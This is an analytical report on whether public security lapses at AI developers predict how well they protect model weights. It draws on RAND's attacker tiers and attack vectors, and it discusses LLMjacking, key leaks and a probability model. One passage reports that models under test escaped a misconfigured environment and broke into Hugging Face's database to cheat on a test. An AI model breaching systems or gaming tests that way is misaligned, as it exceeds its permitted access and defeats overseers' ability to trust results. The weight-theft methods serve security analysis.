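# Do application-layer security lapses predict how well AI developers protect model weights?

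## What is being predicted, and from what

AI developers sometimes make security mistakes that anyone with an internet connection can find. They may leave a database open without a password, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did in January 2025, or publish a secret key in shared code. Observers often infer that a company this careless with its customers' records must also guard its model weights badly, though they cannot see how the weights are protected. Model weights are the files that hold a trained AI model, and a developer that sells access to a model depends on nobody else having them. The strength of the inference depends on which thief one has in mind, what the open database and the weights have in common, and whether anyone can check the conclusion.

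### Weights and what a copy is worth

The model behind a chatbot is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training uses enormous quantities of text and computation to adjust these numbers until the model produces useful answers. There are billions of them, according to the CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how attackers might steal weights, reports that the file storing them runs to terabytes for the most advanced models. Almost everything else a customer uses, from the login page to the billing system, is ordinary software around that file.

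Most of the cost of a model comes from producing its weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Someone who steals the weights therefore avoids nearly all of that expense, but still needs suitable computers, some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure that determines how the weights are used. RAND notes that it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

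The developer also cannot limit the damage after a theft. While the weights stay on its machines, customers only send requests and receive answers, and the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and tighten its safeguards. A thief can run a stolen copy out of the developer's sight. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, lead author of the RAND study, explains that a thief can also train away the model's refusals. Nor can the developer recall the stolen copy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weights that a developer publishes on purpose, since hosting sites can take a model down but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

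Asked whether the loss fades as newer models overtake the stolen one, Nevo thought it depended on what one is worried about. In a race between countries, the theft might be worth years of progress, though later models would gradually erode that lead. But if the stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its maker has built a better one.

### Lapses in the application layer

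The application layer consists of the websites, apps, programming interfaces, supporting databases and published code through which a developer's product reaches its users. A lapse is an avoidable security failure in this layer, such as an open database or a published key, whether or not an attacker ever used it. An intrusion means that somebody got in without permission. Finding an open database does not establish whether anyone got in or what they could have reached from there.

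Attackers constantly look for exposed AI services. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, most of them searches for reachable models, attempts to use stolen keys and probes for exposed configuration files. One visitor sent complete instructions for an automated attacker that would use any model it reached to plan break-ins while the owner paid the bill. Security companies call this practice LLMjacking. Symantec's researchers call the hijacked system a "stolen model", which can mislead readers because the weights never leave the owner's machine. The hijacker can use the model only until the owner cancels the key or closes the server.

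Some lapses could nevertheless lead to the weights. RAND's list of ways to steal them includes exploiting exposed credentials, incorrect configuration, and extra copies of sensitive data in less secure places. Application-layer incidents involve the same kinds of mistake. But when RAND's experts rated how feasible a method was, they counted a success only if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. Running code on a company laptop with no useful permissions did not count. An exposed password would count if it opened a system from which an intruder could move towards the weights, but not if it opened only a marketing database. Observers usually learn what kind of mistake a company made long before they learn what the exposed system connected to, if they ever do.

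### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 current staff of leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From these interviews and published evidence, they compiled a list of 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting at weights, in nine categories. Some are familiar, such as running unauthorised code or misusing passwords. Others include bribery, eavesdropping, tampering with a supplier's software and armed break-in. Two methods, model extraction and model distillation, need no access to the weights file, because the attacker reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers to queries. RAND kept a method on the list if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public.

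The methods a developer has to worry about, among these, depend on who is attacking. RAND sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop attackers in the matching tier. The table lists each level with the rough resources Nevo gave for its attacker tier in his interview and a few of the protective measures in RAND's benchmarks.

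| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | Several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
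| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Dozens of people, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but start with access | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hundreds of people, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Thousands of people, perhaps $1 billion | Storage on a network with no link to the outside world |

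RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that nobody could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop.

Each level is defined by a type of attacker, so whether a developer's security is good depends on who is attacking. A developer at SL2 has good security against a lone, opportunistic professional but poor security against an intelligence service. Nevo complained to Rodriguez and Harris that people tend to ask whether a system is secure or insecure, and he designed the tiers to replace that question. Anyone who infers from an open database that a developer's weights are poorly protected should specify which attackers they mean.

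The mistakes that make headlines mostly involve practices at the bottom of RAND's scale. SL1 includes controlling access to sensitive assets. SL2 includes monitoring configurations and training staff on what configuration errors can do, and RAND says the main concern at that level is to leave no blind spots. An open database therefore looks like a failure of basic practice, and it bears most directly on whether a developer could stop amateurs and opportunists. The absence of visible lapses is much less informative, because a company could keep every database closed and every key private while having none of the isolated storage or insider controls of SL3 and SL4.

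The benchmarks are cumulative, which gives the sceptical observer some support. An organisation at SL3 has, by definition, put in place all the controls of SL1 and SL2, including protections for networks and assets other than the weights. On paper, then, a developer with poor basic security cannot hold a high level. But RAND defines the levels for systems, and one company may run many systems with different protection. Whether lapses in one system are evidence about another depends on how the company is organised, which RAND's definitions don't cover.

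A high security level in most areas does not make up for a gap in another. Nevo calls security roughly "a weakest link kind of game". In his clearest example, a developer gives 50 employees full permission to read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. A scan of the company's websites would not reveal how many people hold that permission.

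The upper levels of the scale are also less settled than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require and what weaker attackers can do, but they disagreed about the strongest attackers. Some said the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Nevo thinks the evidence rules out the claim that ordinary industry practice is enough, but that the more pessimistic view goes somewhat too far, since states have failed to obtain some secrets they wanted.

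### Ranking developers and forecasting thefts

"Lapses predict weight security" can mean that lapses help rank developers, so that of two companies, the one with more lapses probably has weights that are easier to copy. It can also mean that lapses help forecast theft, so that a company with a bad record is more likely to have its weights stolen within, say, the next two years. A sign can be useful for ranking developers even if it barely helps forecast theft.

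A developer's risk of losing its weights depends on how often attackers try to steal them as well as on how well it protects them. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attackers make *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a careful developer has the most sought-after model in the world and faces 100 attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. Its chance of losing the weights is about 63 per cent. A second invented developer is careless, and each attempt on its weights has a 5 per cent chance of success, but it faces only five attempts, so its chance of losing them is lower, at about 23 per cent, despite its worse security.

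Developers' rankings on weight security can change with the attacker. A developer with few security lapses on its website and 300 people able to read the weights may do better against outside criminals than one with many lapses and ten such people, but worse against a bribed employee. Comparisons therefore need to specify the tier of attacker. They also need an independent measure of how well each developer protects its weights, and developers rarely publish enough detail for one.

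### Why the outcome is hard to observe

It is hard to test the inference by checking whether developers whose weights were stolen had a history of lapses, because almost no such thefts are known. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The two statements are compatible if a leak by somebody who had received the file legitimately is not a theft. Nevo said Meta was giving LLaMA to almost anyone who asked nicely, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer. Nevo did not regard either leak as the kind of loss his study was about.

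The closest public case since then occurred in the autumn of 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), citing the company's own notice, reports that intruders reached unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. This confirmed access to weights goes beyond what was on the public record a year earlier, but it falls short of confirmed copying of a leading developer's finished model. Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models, disclosed a separate intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to some internal datasets and credentials and no sign of tampering with public models. The company had not yet finished checking whether the intruders had reached partner or customer data.

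The list could be empty even if thefts have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and nothing goes missing. Patient intruders often stay hidden for a long time. The SolarWinds operation placed hidden entry points in 18,000 organisations through a routine software update, and by Nevo's account the intruders had about 14 months of undetected access. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Criminal attacks are easier to count because criminals usually want money and eventually have to demand it or sell something. The public record is therefore least complete for the attackers who would most want a leading model and be best at stealing it.

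The record of confirmed weight thefts may also be least complete for the developers with the worst security. A company that does not log access to its weights is easier to steal from and less likely to notice a theft. If careless developers lose weights without knowing it, a list of confirmed thefts would make them look more secure than they are, and a test based on that list would understate any connection between lapses and thefts. There are too few confirmed cases to run such a test anyway, because careful and careless developers have nearly the same record. The evidence has to come from other sources: sectors where breaches are common enough to count, incidents in which intruders got part of the way to model files, and what is known directly about how developers store and guard their weights.

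### Developers that publish their weights

Much of the question doesn't apply to developers that publish their weights. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of release choices, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through models that customers can reach only over the internet, to open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone may download. RAND left open-weight models out of its study, reasoning that nothing is gained by securing particular copies of a file that is already public. DeepSeek's exposed database, probably the most often cited lapse, therefore belongs to a developer that publishes the weights of its best-known model.

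A developer that publishes its weights still has things to protect. It may have models in training or awaiting release, and it has unpublished training data and code, since most open-weight releases include only the weights and what is needed to run them. A thief who took an unreleased model would have it before everyone else, and might get a version that the developer had decided never to publish. An application-layer lapse can be a sign of weak security, but it can also expose data and code directly, for example if an open database holds the training data or a public code archive contains the private source.

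The limit applies model by model, because many companies publish the weights of some models and withhold others. OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025 but keeps the weights of its main models private, and Mistral has published its smaller models while charging for access to its larger ones. A company that plans to release a model in a month has little reason to spend heavily on hiding it until then. Loose handling of those weights may therefore reflect a decision about what is worth protecting rather than carelessness, in which case it would be poor evidence of how the company treats the weights it intends to keep.

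## The argument from security culture and the argument from separate systems

People who infer from an exposed database that a company protects its weights badly usually assume that carelessness is company-wide, so a lapse in one place makes lapses elsewhere more likely. Sceptics reply that different people guard the weights, with different tools, and that nearly every company that ships software quickly makes mistakes on its website. Both arguments mostly appear as a sentence or two of comment on a particular incident, but both have more support than those comments convey.

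### The argument from culture

Security culture means the shared habits, priorities and incentives that shape how carefully an organisation's staff treat security. Security competes with other work for time and money, and senior managers decide how many security engineers to hire, whether a launch can wait for a review, and whether an engineer who delays a launch is penalised. These decisions affect both the team that builds the website and the team that stores the weights. Staff also move between teams and take their habits with them. An engineer who has learned that nobody minds a password in a shared script will probably write the next script the same way, whatever it gives access to.

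So when a product team skips an obvious check, outsiders learn something about the pressures inside the company. The argument works even if some teams are more careless than others, as long as care in one part of a company is positively correlated with care in another.

Turner, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that most startups are not safety-minded because most founders are not. His counterexample was trading firms, some of which were careful from the outset. If he is right, an AI developer's level of care is fairly stable, so a lapse this year is also evidence of how careful it will be next year. He also pointed out that careless trading firms eventually collapse, so the survivors give an exaggerated impression of how careful founders typically were. Theft of weights probably doesn't eliminate careless AI developers in the same way, since they may never notice it.

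Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was much harsher in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, writing that leading American AI developers measured their security against "random tech startups" and that, when a choice was hard, "startup attitudes and commercial interests prevail". He explained that a company might lose its place in the race if it adopted a measure that slowed its research by 10 per cent, even if the country would be better off with every company accepting the delay. He also wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important research secrets, with almost no vetting, and that companies kept some of their material on outside online services that were easy to hack.

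Aschenbrenner documented little of this, and he was describing the companies of mid-2024 while arguing for a government-led security programme. Even if he was right, his claim does little to help rank developers. If they all had the culture of an ordinary startup, that would explain why weights were poorly protected everywhere, but a lapse at one company would give observers no new information about the others.

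Aschenbrenner made a partial exception for Google DeepMind, which he thought perhaps had the best security of the group because it could draw on Google's infrastructure. This is the culture argument applied favourably, inferring that a company that protects its customers well probably protects its weights well too. But he also read DeepMind's own safety framework as an admission that its weight protection was at the lowest level, with only the most basic measures in place. On his account, Google's good product security went with weight security that was perhaps better than its competitors' but still poor.

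Repeated lapses make the argument more persuasive. In May 2025 the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had left a key to private models in public code for two months. A second xAI key appeared in public code that July. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that one leak is a mistake, but repeated leaks of the same kind of key are a sign of "deeper negligence and a broken security culture".

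Repeated leaks are harder to explain as bad luck, but it is unclear whose culture they reflect. Marko Elez, who published the second key, was working for the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, although he had earlier worked for several of Musk's companies. The site's May story described the first leaker as a member of xAI's technical staff, but its July story described that person as another employee of the department. When an outside user publishes a key, the leak reflects that user's habits more than those of the people who guard xAI's weights. xAI's own conduct mattered more once the leak was known, because only xAI could cancel the key. Caturegli said the key still worked after Elez's code was taken down, but that was only about a day after Elez published it.

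### The argument from separate systems

In March 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, left close to 3,000 unpublished files accessible to anyone without a login, including a draft announcement of an unreleased model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that the files were in Anthropic's website publishing system, which made every upload public unless somebody marked it private. The company blamed human error in configuring an external tool and said the drafts "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture".

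That reply is the simplest form of the argument from separate systems. A fuller version adds that a developer has limited security staff, and guarding blog images as strictly as weights would waste their time. A sensible developer puts its best people and strictest controls where a loss would do the most harm and accepts more risk elsewhere. Lapses in less sensitive systems are therefore compatible with strong protection of the weights. The two could even be linked, if the company has moved staff from those systems to protecting the weights.

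The mistakes also differ in kind. Someone can expose a file by forgetting to mark it private only in a system that publishes by default, which suits a website but would be absurd for stored weights. Stealing weights requires defeating permissions, monitoring and limits on copying, and a misconfigured web tool reveals little about those controls. Companies differ in whether their system design actually keeps web tools and weight storage separate.

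The other part of the argument is that if nearly every company that releases software quickly has lapses, a lapse does little to distinguish well protected companies from poorly protected ones. Nolan lists comparable accidents at other companies. Apple revealed iPhone names through its website in 2018, and in late 2025 it shipped its redesigned App Store with debugging files that made the site's code readable. Google, Nintendo and Epic Games have also exposed internal material.

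Such a list shows that rich and experienced companies make these mistakes, but not how often. Apple's two leaks were seven years apart, whereas Anthropic had two within days of each other. The comparison is rough because nobody has fully counted either company's lapses, but some companies could have many more than others even if every company has some.

The second Anthropic lapse is harder to dismiss than the first. The company published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, when it meant to publish only the finished version that computers run. The source code was around 500,000 lines long, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Roy Paz, a researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had bypassed the normal release checks to save time. Large companies usually require several approvals before code goes out, he said, and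 Anthropic apparently had no such process.

Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal safeguards and that the cause was human error in packaging the release. Both accounts reflect badly on the company, because either someone bypassed the checks or the checks let the whole source code through. An early version of the same tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. This was a core product that Anthropic's own engineers released, so the company could not blame an unimportant outside tool, as it had for a lapse a few days earlier. However, the weights were not exposed, which is what the separate-systems argument predicts.

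The main weakness of the sceptics' argument is that outsiders have to trust that the systems are separate. A company has an interest in denying any connection between an exposed system and its weights. Separate teams may also answer to the same executives, who set their budgets and deadlines.

### The ChatGPT history bug of March 2023

A 2023 failure at OpenAI is useful for comparing the two arguments because the company published a technical account of it. On 20 March OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat histories. According to the BBC's *ChatGPT bug leaked users' conversation histories*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company felt "awful" about a "significant" error.

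OpenAI's server kept copies of user information in Redis, a free and widely used program that holds data in memory, so that it did not have to search the main database for every request. OpenAI explained that the server reached Redis through a pool of shared connections, each of which became free for the next request once it had returned an answer. If the server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection and the next request picked it up. The fault was in redis-py, the free library that linked the server to Redis. Most stray answers caused an error, but some happened to match the expected data type, and the server accepted them. A change OpenAI made to its server early on 20 March caused a surge of cancelled requests, which gave every connection a small chance of returning another user's data.

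The same fault may have exposed payment details, such as the last four digits of a card number, for 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. One participant in an online discussion took the episode as evidence that OpenAI lacked a security mindset. This person argued that attitudes to security are fairly uniform across a company, so carelessness with user data suggests carelessness in protecting AI research.

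Another participant disagreed completely, arguing that any organisation with a public website could have suffered the same bug, so it was no evidence at all about OpenAI's culture. In this participant's view, OpenAI could have avoided the bug only by exhaustively testing all the outside software it used, finding a better way to choose software than picking an old, respected and actively maintained library, or giving each user a private database, and no ordinary company does any of these things.

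Supporters of the culture argument replied that Google and American Express would have been less likely to have the same leak. Google almost certainly uses Redis, but it would be a scandal if a Gmail user saw a stranger's messages. Careful companies assume that components will fail and design the rest of the system to contain the failure. OpenAI could have checked that each response from Redis belonged to the user who made the request, waited before installing new versions of the library, or tested the whole application under heavy load before releasing changes. Supporters said its failure to take such precautions was limited evidence about management's attitude.

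OpenAI's account supports this answer on one point. After the bug, OpenAI added checks that data from Redis match the requesting user. Its critics had named this precaution, and adding it showed that it was feasible. TechHQ's *ChatGPT bug exposes Redis vulnerablity issue* also notes that the effect of the fault depended on how an application handled errors. OpenAI's own change triggered the surge. So not every website using the same library would have shown customers each other's data.

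The sceptic still has a good point, because adding a check after an accident is easier than thinking of it beforehand. If nearly all companies that protect their secrets well had such a check in March 2023, its absence at OpenAI was a bad sign, but if only a few did, the bug was mostly bad luck. Neither side knew how many did.

### The dispute as a probability model

The two sides disagree about how much more often lapses occur at companies that protect their weights badly than at companies that protect them well. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the share of the first group that has lapses by the share of the second group that does. A ratio of 1 means that lapses are equally common in both groups and carry no information about weight security.

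When the sign appears, an observer can update their estimate by multiplying their earlier odds that the company protects its weights badly by the likelihood ratio. Odds of 1 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 3 to 75 per cent.

The numbers in this example are invented because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer protects its weights badly against a particular type of attacker. Suppose also that 80 per cent of badly protected developers have a public lapse, compared with 55 per cent of well protected ones. The likelihood ratio is 80/55, or about 1.45, so learning of a lapse raises the observer's estimate from 50 to 59 per cent.

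| What the observer sees | Share of badly protected developers | Share of well protected developers | Likelihood ratio | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public lapse | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 59% |
| Two independent lapses | 64% | 30% | 2.12 | 68% |
| Two lapses with one cause | 80% | 55% | 1.45 | 59% |
| No public lapse | 20% | 45% | 0.44 | 31% |
| A rare sign | 16% | 2% | 8 | 89% |

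A second lapse moves the estimate to 68 per cent if it is independent of the first, meaning that, among companies with equally good weight protection, having one lapse makes the other no more likely. A second lapse with the same cause as the first does not change the estimate. In March 2023, a single fault in one library caused ChatGPT to expose both chat titles and payment details, so an observer should count the two exposures as one lapse. Anthropic's 3,000 files also count as one lapse, because a single default setting made them public.

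Anthropic's two source-code leaks are a more awkward case. The second adds separate evidence even though the two appear to have a similar cause. After the first leak, in February 2025, the company had about a year to add a check that would catch the mistake, so the second is evidence of how it follows up its errors, which the first could not provide.

The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to make a strong inference. A sign that appears at 16 per cent of badly protected developers and 2 per cent of well protected ones has a ratio of 8, so seeing it once is stronger evidence than seeing two ordinary lapses. The sign has to be something a well protected company almost never does. A plausible candidate is leaving a working key to a model's training computers in public code for weeks after a warning. Because such a sign is rare, its absence is only weak evidence of good protection,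 and a developer without it still has a 46 per cent chance of being badly protected.

Common signs, by contrast, cannot be very informative. One survey of leading AI companies found leaked secrets at 65 per cent of them. If half of all developers protect their weights badly, a sign that 65 per cent of developers show can be at most 3.3 times as common among the badly protected developers as among the others, and only if every badly protected developer shows it. If fewer of them show it, more of the others must, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

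How much a lapse tells us also depends on the starting estimate, which varies with the attacker. For the most capable states, which RAND thought in 2024 no developer could stop, the estimate is already close to 100 per cent, so a lapse cannot raise it much. For amateurs it might be 10 per cent, and one ordinary lapse with a ratio of 1.45 would raise it to 14 per cent.

### What each side would change in the model

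The figures of 80 and 55 per cent could come from a company-wide culture that affects lapses and weight protection separately. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all developers have a careless culture. Of the careless developers, 75 per cent protect their weights badly and 92.5 per cent have a public lapse. Of the careful ones, 25 per cent protect their weights badly and 42.5 per cent have a lapse. Three-quarters of the developers with badly protected weights are then careless, so 0.75 × 92.5 + 0.25 × 42.5 = 80 per cent of them have a lapse. The same calculation gives 55 per cent for developers with well-protected weights.

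People who stress separate systems think the figures of 75 and 25 per cent are too far apart. If culture made no difference to weight protection, both would be 50 per cent, and a lapse would be no evidence of how well the company protected its weights, even if it proved that the company was careless. The participant who said that any website could have had the Redis bug was disputing a different figure, the 42.5 per cent of careful companies with a lapse. If careful companies had such bugs as often as careless ones, the bug would not even be evidence of a careless culture.

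Someone who accepts the argument from security culture would adjust the numbers in the other direction. But even if every careless company protected its weights badly and every careful one protected them well, one lapse would raise the estimate only to 69 per cent, because so many careful companies have lapses. A strong inference from a single lapse requires evidence both that culture is uniform across a company and that careful companies rarely have lapses of that type. Studies of whether small failures predict large ones in other industries provide evidence mostly about uniformity.

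In this version of the model, each lapse is evidence about the weights only because it is evidence about the culture. Two lapses give an estimate of 66 per cent, slightly less than the 68 in the table, and five give 74. No number of lapses can push the estimate above 75 per cent, because they can only make the observer surer that the company is careless, and a quarter of careless companies protect their weights well. To raise the estimate further, the observer needs evidence about the weights themselves, or a lapse in a system close to them.

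### Which lapses come to light

The record of public lapses depends on who looked, and where. For example, GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, automatically found the first xAI key on 2 March 2025 and emailed a warning to the person who had published it. GitGuardian sent hundreds of similar emails at the time and did not investigate further. Only the person's x.ai email address distinguished this leak from the others. The leak became news two months later, when Caturegli found the key independently and wrote about it on LinkedIn.

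If the owner of that address had acted on the email, the public would probably never have heard of the leak. Companies whose staff respond to private warnings have shorter public records than companies whose staff ignore them, and that is a fair reason for their records to differ. But a small company can also have a short record because no journalist would have covered its leaked key, while almost any news outlet would cover a leaked key to models that Musk's companies use.

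A company's record of known lapses also depends on how much it makes public. Scanners that look for exposed keys in public code have more to search when a developer publishes many programs, or when its staff do so in their own time. Some developers also invite outside scrutiny. OpenAI, for example, rewards outside researchers who report flaws, which should make its products safer but also means that people find more flaws in them than they would in the products of a company that offers no reward.

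The amount of searching also changes over time. According to Nolan's article on the unpublished files, AI coding tools can automate the search for material that companies have left publicly accessible, and can spot patterns in file names that a person would miss. If so, people will find more lapses in 2026 than in 2023 even if developers have become no more careless, and a company's recent record will look worse than it is when compared with its earlier one. News coverage may have a similar effect, since an editor who has just published one story about a company has more reason to publish another.

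A company may have no public lapses because it has none or because nobody has looked for them. In the probability model, the 80 and 55 per cent can be read as the shares of developers with a lapse that a thorough search would find. If outsiders search a company so little that they would find only one such lapse in ten, the absence of a public lapse lowers the estimate from 50 to 49 per cent, rather than to 31.

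A public lapse keeps its ratio of 1.45 as long as researchers search both types of company equally hard, which they may not do. Suppose the famous developers have the best weight protection, because they have the most money and the most to lose, and researchers find every lapse at those companies but only half of the lapses elsewhere. Public lapses then appear at 55 per cent of well protected developers and 40 per cent of badly protected ones. An observer who ignored fame would treat a lapse as weak evidence of good weight protection, and lower the estimated chance of bad protection to 42 per cent. The real effect may be much smaller, but its direction is plausible. A fair comparison needs the same search applied to every company, or at least companies that attract similar attention.

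### A sign of culture or a first step in an attack

According to the culture argument, a lapse matters even if the exposed system is worthless to a thief, because the habits that caused it may also have weakened other systems. Such a lapse gives outsiders evidence about the company's security without changing the chance of a theft. But a lapse can also make theft more likely by giving a thief access to a system or information that helps them reach the weights.

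Writers often group application flaws with intrusions, which obscures what each shows about weight security. In July 2024, *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) opened with one of each. An engineer had noticed that the ChatGPT app for Mac stored users' conversations as plain text, and a previously undisclosed attack on OpenAI had come to light. The app's flaw exposed conversations on the user's own machine. It gave nobody a way into OpenAI, so it could only be a sign of how the company built software. The attack was an intrusion, and how much it matters for the weights depends on what the intruder reached.

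A lapse can help an attacker reach the weights even if it is weak evidence about a company's overall security. A generally careful company might leave one working key in an old file, and if that key opens a system next to the weights, the company's good habits elsewhere won't help. Other lapses are strong evidence of poor security but give an attacker no route to the weights, as when a company ignores repeated warnings about a marketing site that isn't connected to its other systems. Once a company has cancelled a published key and checked that nobody used it, the key is useless to a thief, but the fact that the company published it is still evidence about its security practices.

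A source code leak can leave the weights unexposed and still help attackers. The 2026 Claude Code leak did not include the weights, but Paz thought the greater danger was that the code might reveal Anthropic's internal interfaces and processes, which could help sophisticated attackers understand how the company deploys its models and get around its safeguards. The version that leaked in February 2025 had also shown how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. That information is useful to someone planning an intrusion but does not by itself give them access, and Anthropic said the 2026 leak exposed no credentials.

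The xAI keys were closer to the models. According to Caturegli, the key that Elez published gave access to at least 52 models, including one that xAI had created only four days earlier. Anyone with the key could query those models but not download them. An attacker could still use it to get an early start on imitating unreleased models from their answers, but this would take a very large number of queries, which xAI might notice.

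The intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 exploited lapses at two companies, one after the other. OpenAI had misconfigured a test environment that it meant to cut off from the internet, and the models under test got out and broke into Hugging Face's production database to cheat on the test. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems*, a blog post addressed to news organisations, attributes one lapse to each company and concludes that the incident reflects poorly on AI vendors in general. Its account of how one lapse can enable another is sound, because neither would have led to the break-in alone. Its generalisation is weaker, because the post discusses these two companies on account of the incident, which cannot show how many others had isolated their tests properly or closed the same security hole. The writer was also worried about journalists' confidential data,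 not model weights.

Anthropic said that its unpublished drafts did not involve core infrastructure or AI systems, in effect denying that the lapse was a step towards anything valuable. This does not answer the argument from security culture, which does not depend on a thief being able to reach the weights through a blog tool. But Anthropic's denial is easier to check, at least in principle, than a claim of company-wide carelessness. Someone who knew which machines hold the weights, and which accounts, networks and staff they share with the public products, could say whether a given lapse brought an attacker closer to the weights.

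## Where model weights are kept and what product systems share with them

A developer needs a copy of its weights wherever the model runs. Training produces the weights on one group of machines, researchers test them on others, and every group of servers that handles customer requests has to hold them too. Whether a security lapse in a product brings a thief closer to the weights depends on which of these machines the product can reach and what else it shares with them.

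### The machines that hold a copy

Developers train models on a cluster, a large group of computers with accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the arithmetic. The weights change constantly during training, and the developer periodically saves a snapshot of them, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. Each checkpoint is a usable model, even if it is worse than the finished one.

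*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), which proposes a way to protect weights on rented computers, describes training as the more controlled stage, when weights are short-lived and stay within a few tightly managed clusters. This description fits the weights in accelerator memory better than it fits checkpoints, which remain in storage after the run has moved on and which researchers need to be able to open.

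Researchers load checkpoints to measure what a model can do, to compare versions and to train variants for particular jobs, and each variant adds more weights to store. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives an idea of how many variants a large developer accumulates. Besides the main Claude models, its inventory covers versions for national-security customers, versions that customers have adapted for their own use, internal models that produce training data or score other models' answers, and small models that screen for misuse.

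Outside companies do some of the testing of AI models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A testing company does not need the weights, since it can send requests to a model on the developer's servers. But it does need a connection to those servers, and the developer depends on the tester's care as well as its own.

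Developers make more copies of a model's weights once they start selling it. Each server that answers users loads the weights into its accelerators' memory at startup and keeps them there while the service runs, because every answer requires them. Jain and colleagues point out that these copies are fixed and long-lived, and that developers spread them over rented machines in many data centres. They state this as background to their proposal and did not survey developers, but it follows from how the models work.

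Only part of a chat product needs to hold the model weights. The model servers have the weights in memory. The outer part, which includes the website, login page, stored conversations and billing system, can send a user's question to those servers and return the answer without holding the weights. The fault that showed ChatGPT users each other's chat titles in 2023 was in the outer part. A flaw in the model servers would also count as a product flaw, but it would affect machines that hold the weights.

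Developers also serve models to people other than customers. The xAI key that Elez published could query a model that was four days old, so xAI must already have put that model on servers that accepted outside requests. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply human judgements of a model's answers, had exploited a flaw to obtain a key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the key worked for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic says the contractors used models outside their assigned work and that nobody took any weights.

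Cloud partners hold further copies of the weights. According to Anthropic's February inventory, customers could use its main models through the company's own service and through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. The national-security versions ran in Amazon clouds for secret and top-secret work. When a developer rents machines, it controls its own software, while the cloud company owns and runs the hardware and network. A cloud partner's mistake could therefore endanger a developer's weights without appearing in the developer's own record of lapses.

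Anthropic expects model weights to keep getting harder to protect, for three reasons, according to the security blog rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). New computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies in maturity. Models are improving faster than defences, which makes attackers more capable. And as developers close off other ways of getting an unrestricted model, for example by checking customers' identities more strictly, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

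### What the two sides share

Few companies run separate office systems for the people who build the website and the people who train the models. Both groups usually use the same kind of laptop, log in through the same staff account system, keep their code in the same repository, and build and release software with the same tools. The company may also keep its programs' passwords and keys in one central store, and both groups depend on outside suppliers, sometimes the same ones.

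A single login system lets a company require a physical security key from everybody and cut off a departing employee's access in one step. But a failure in a shared system affects everything that relies on it.

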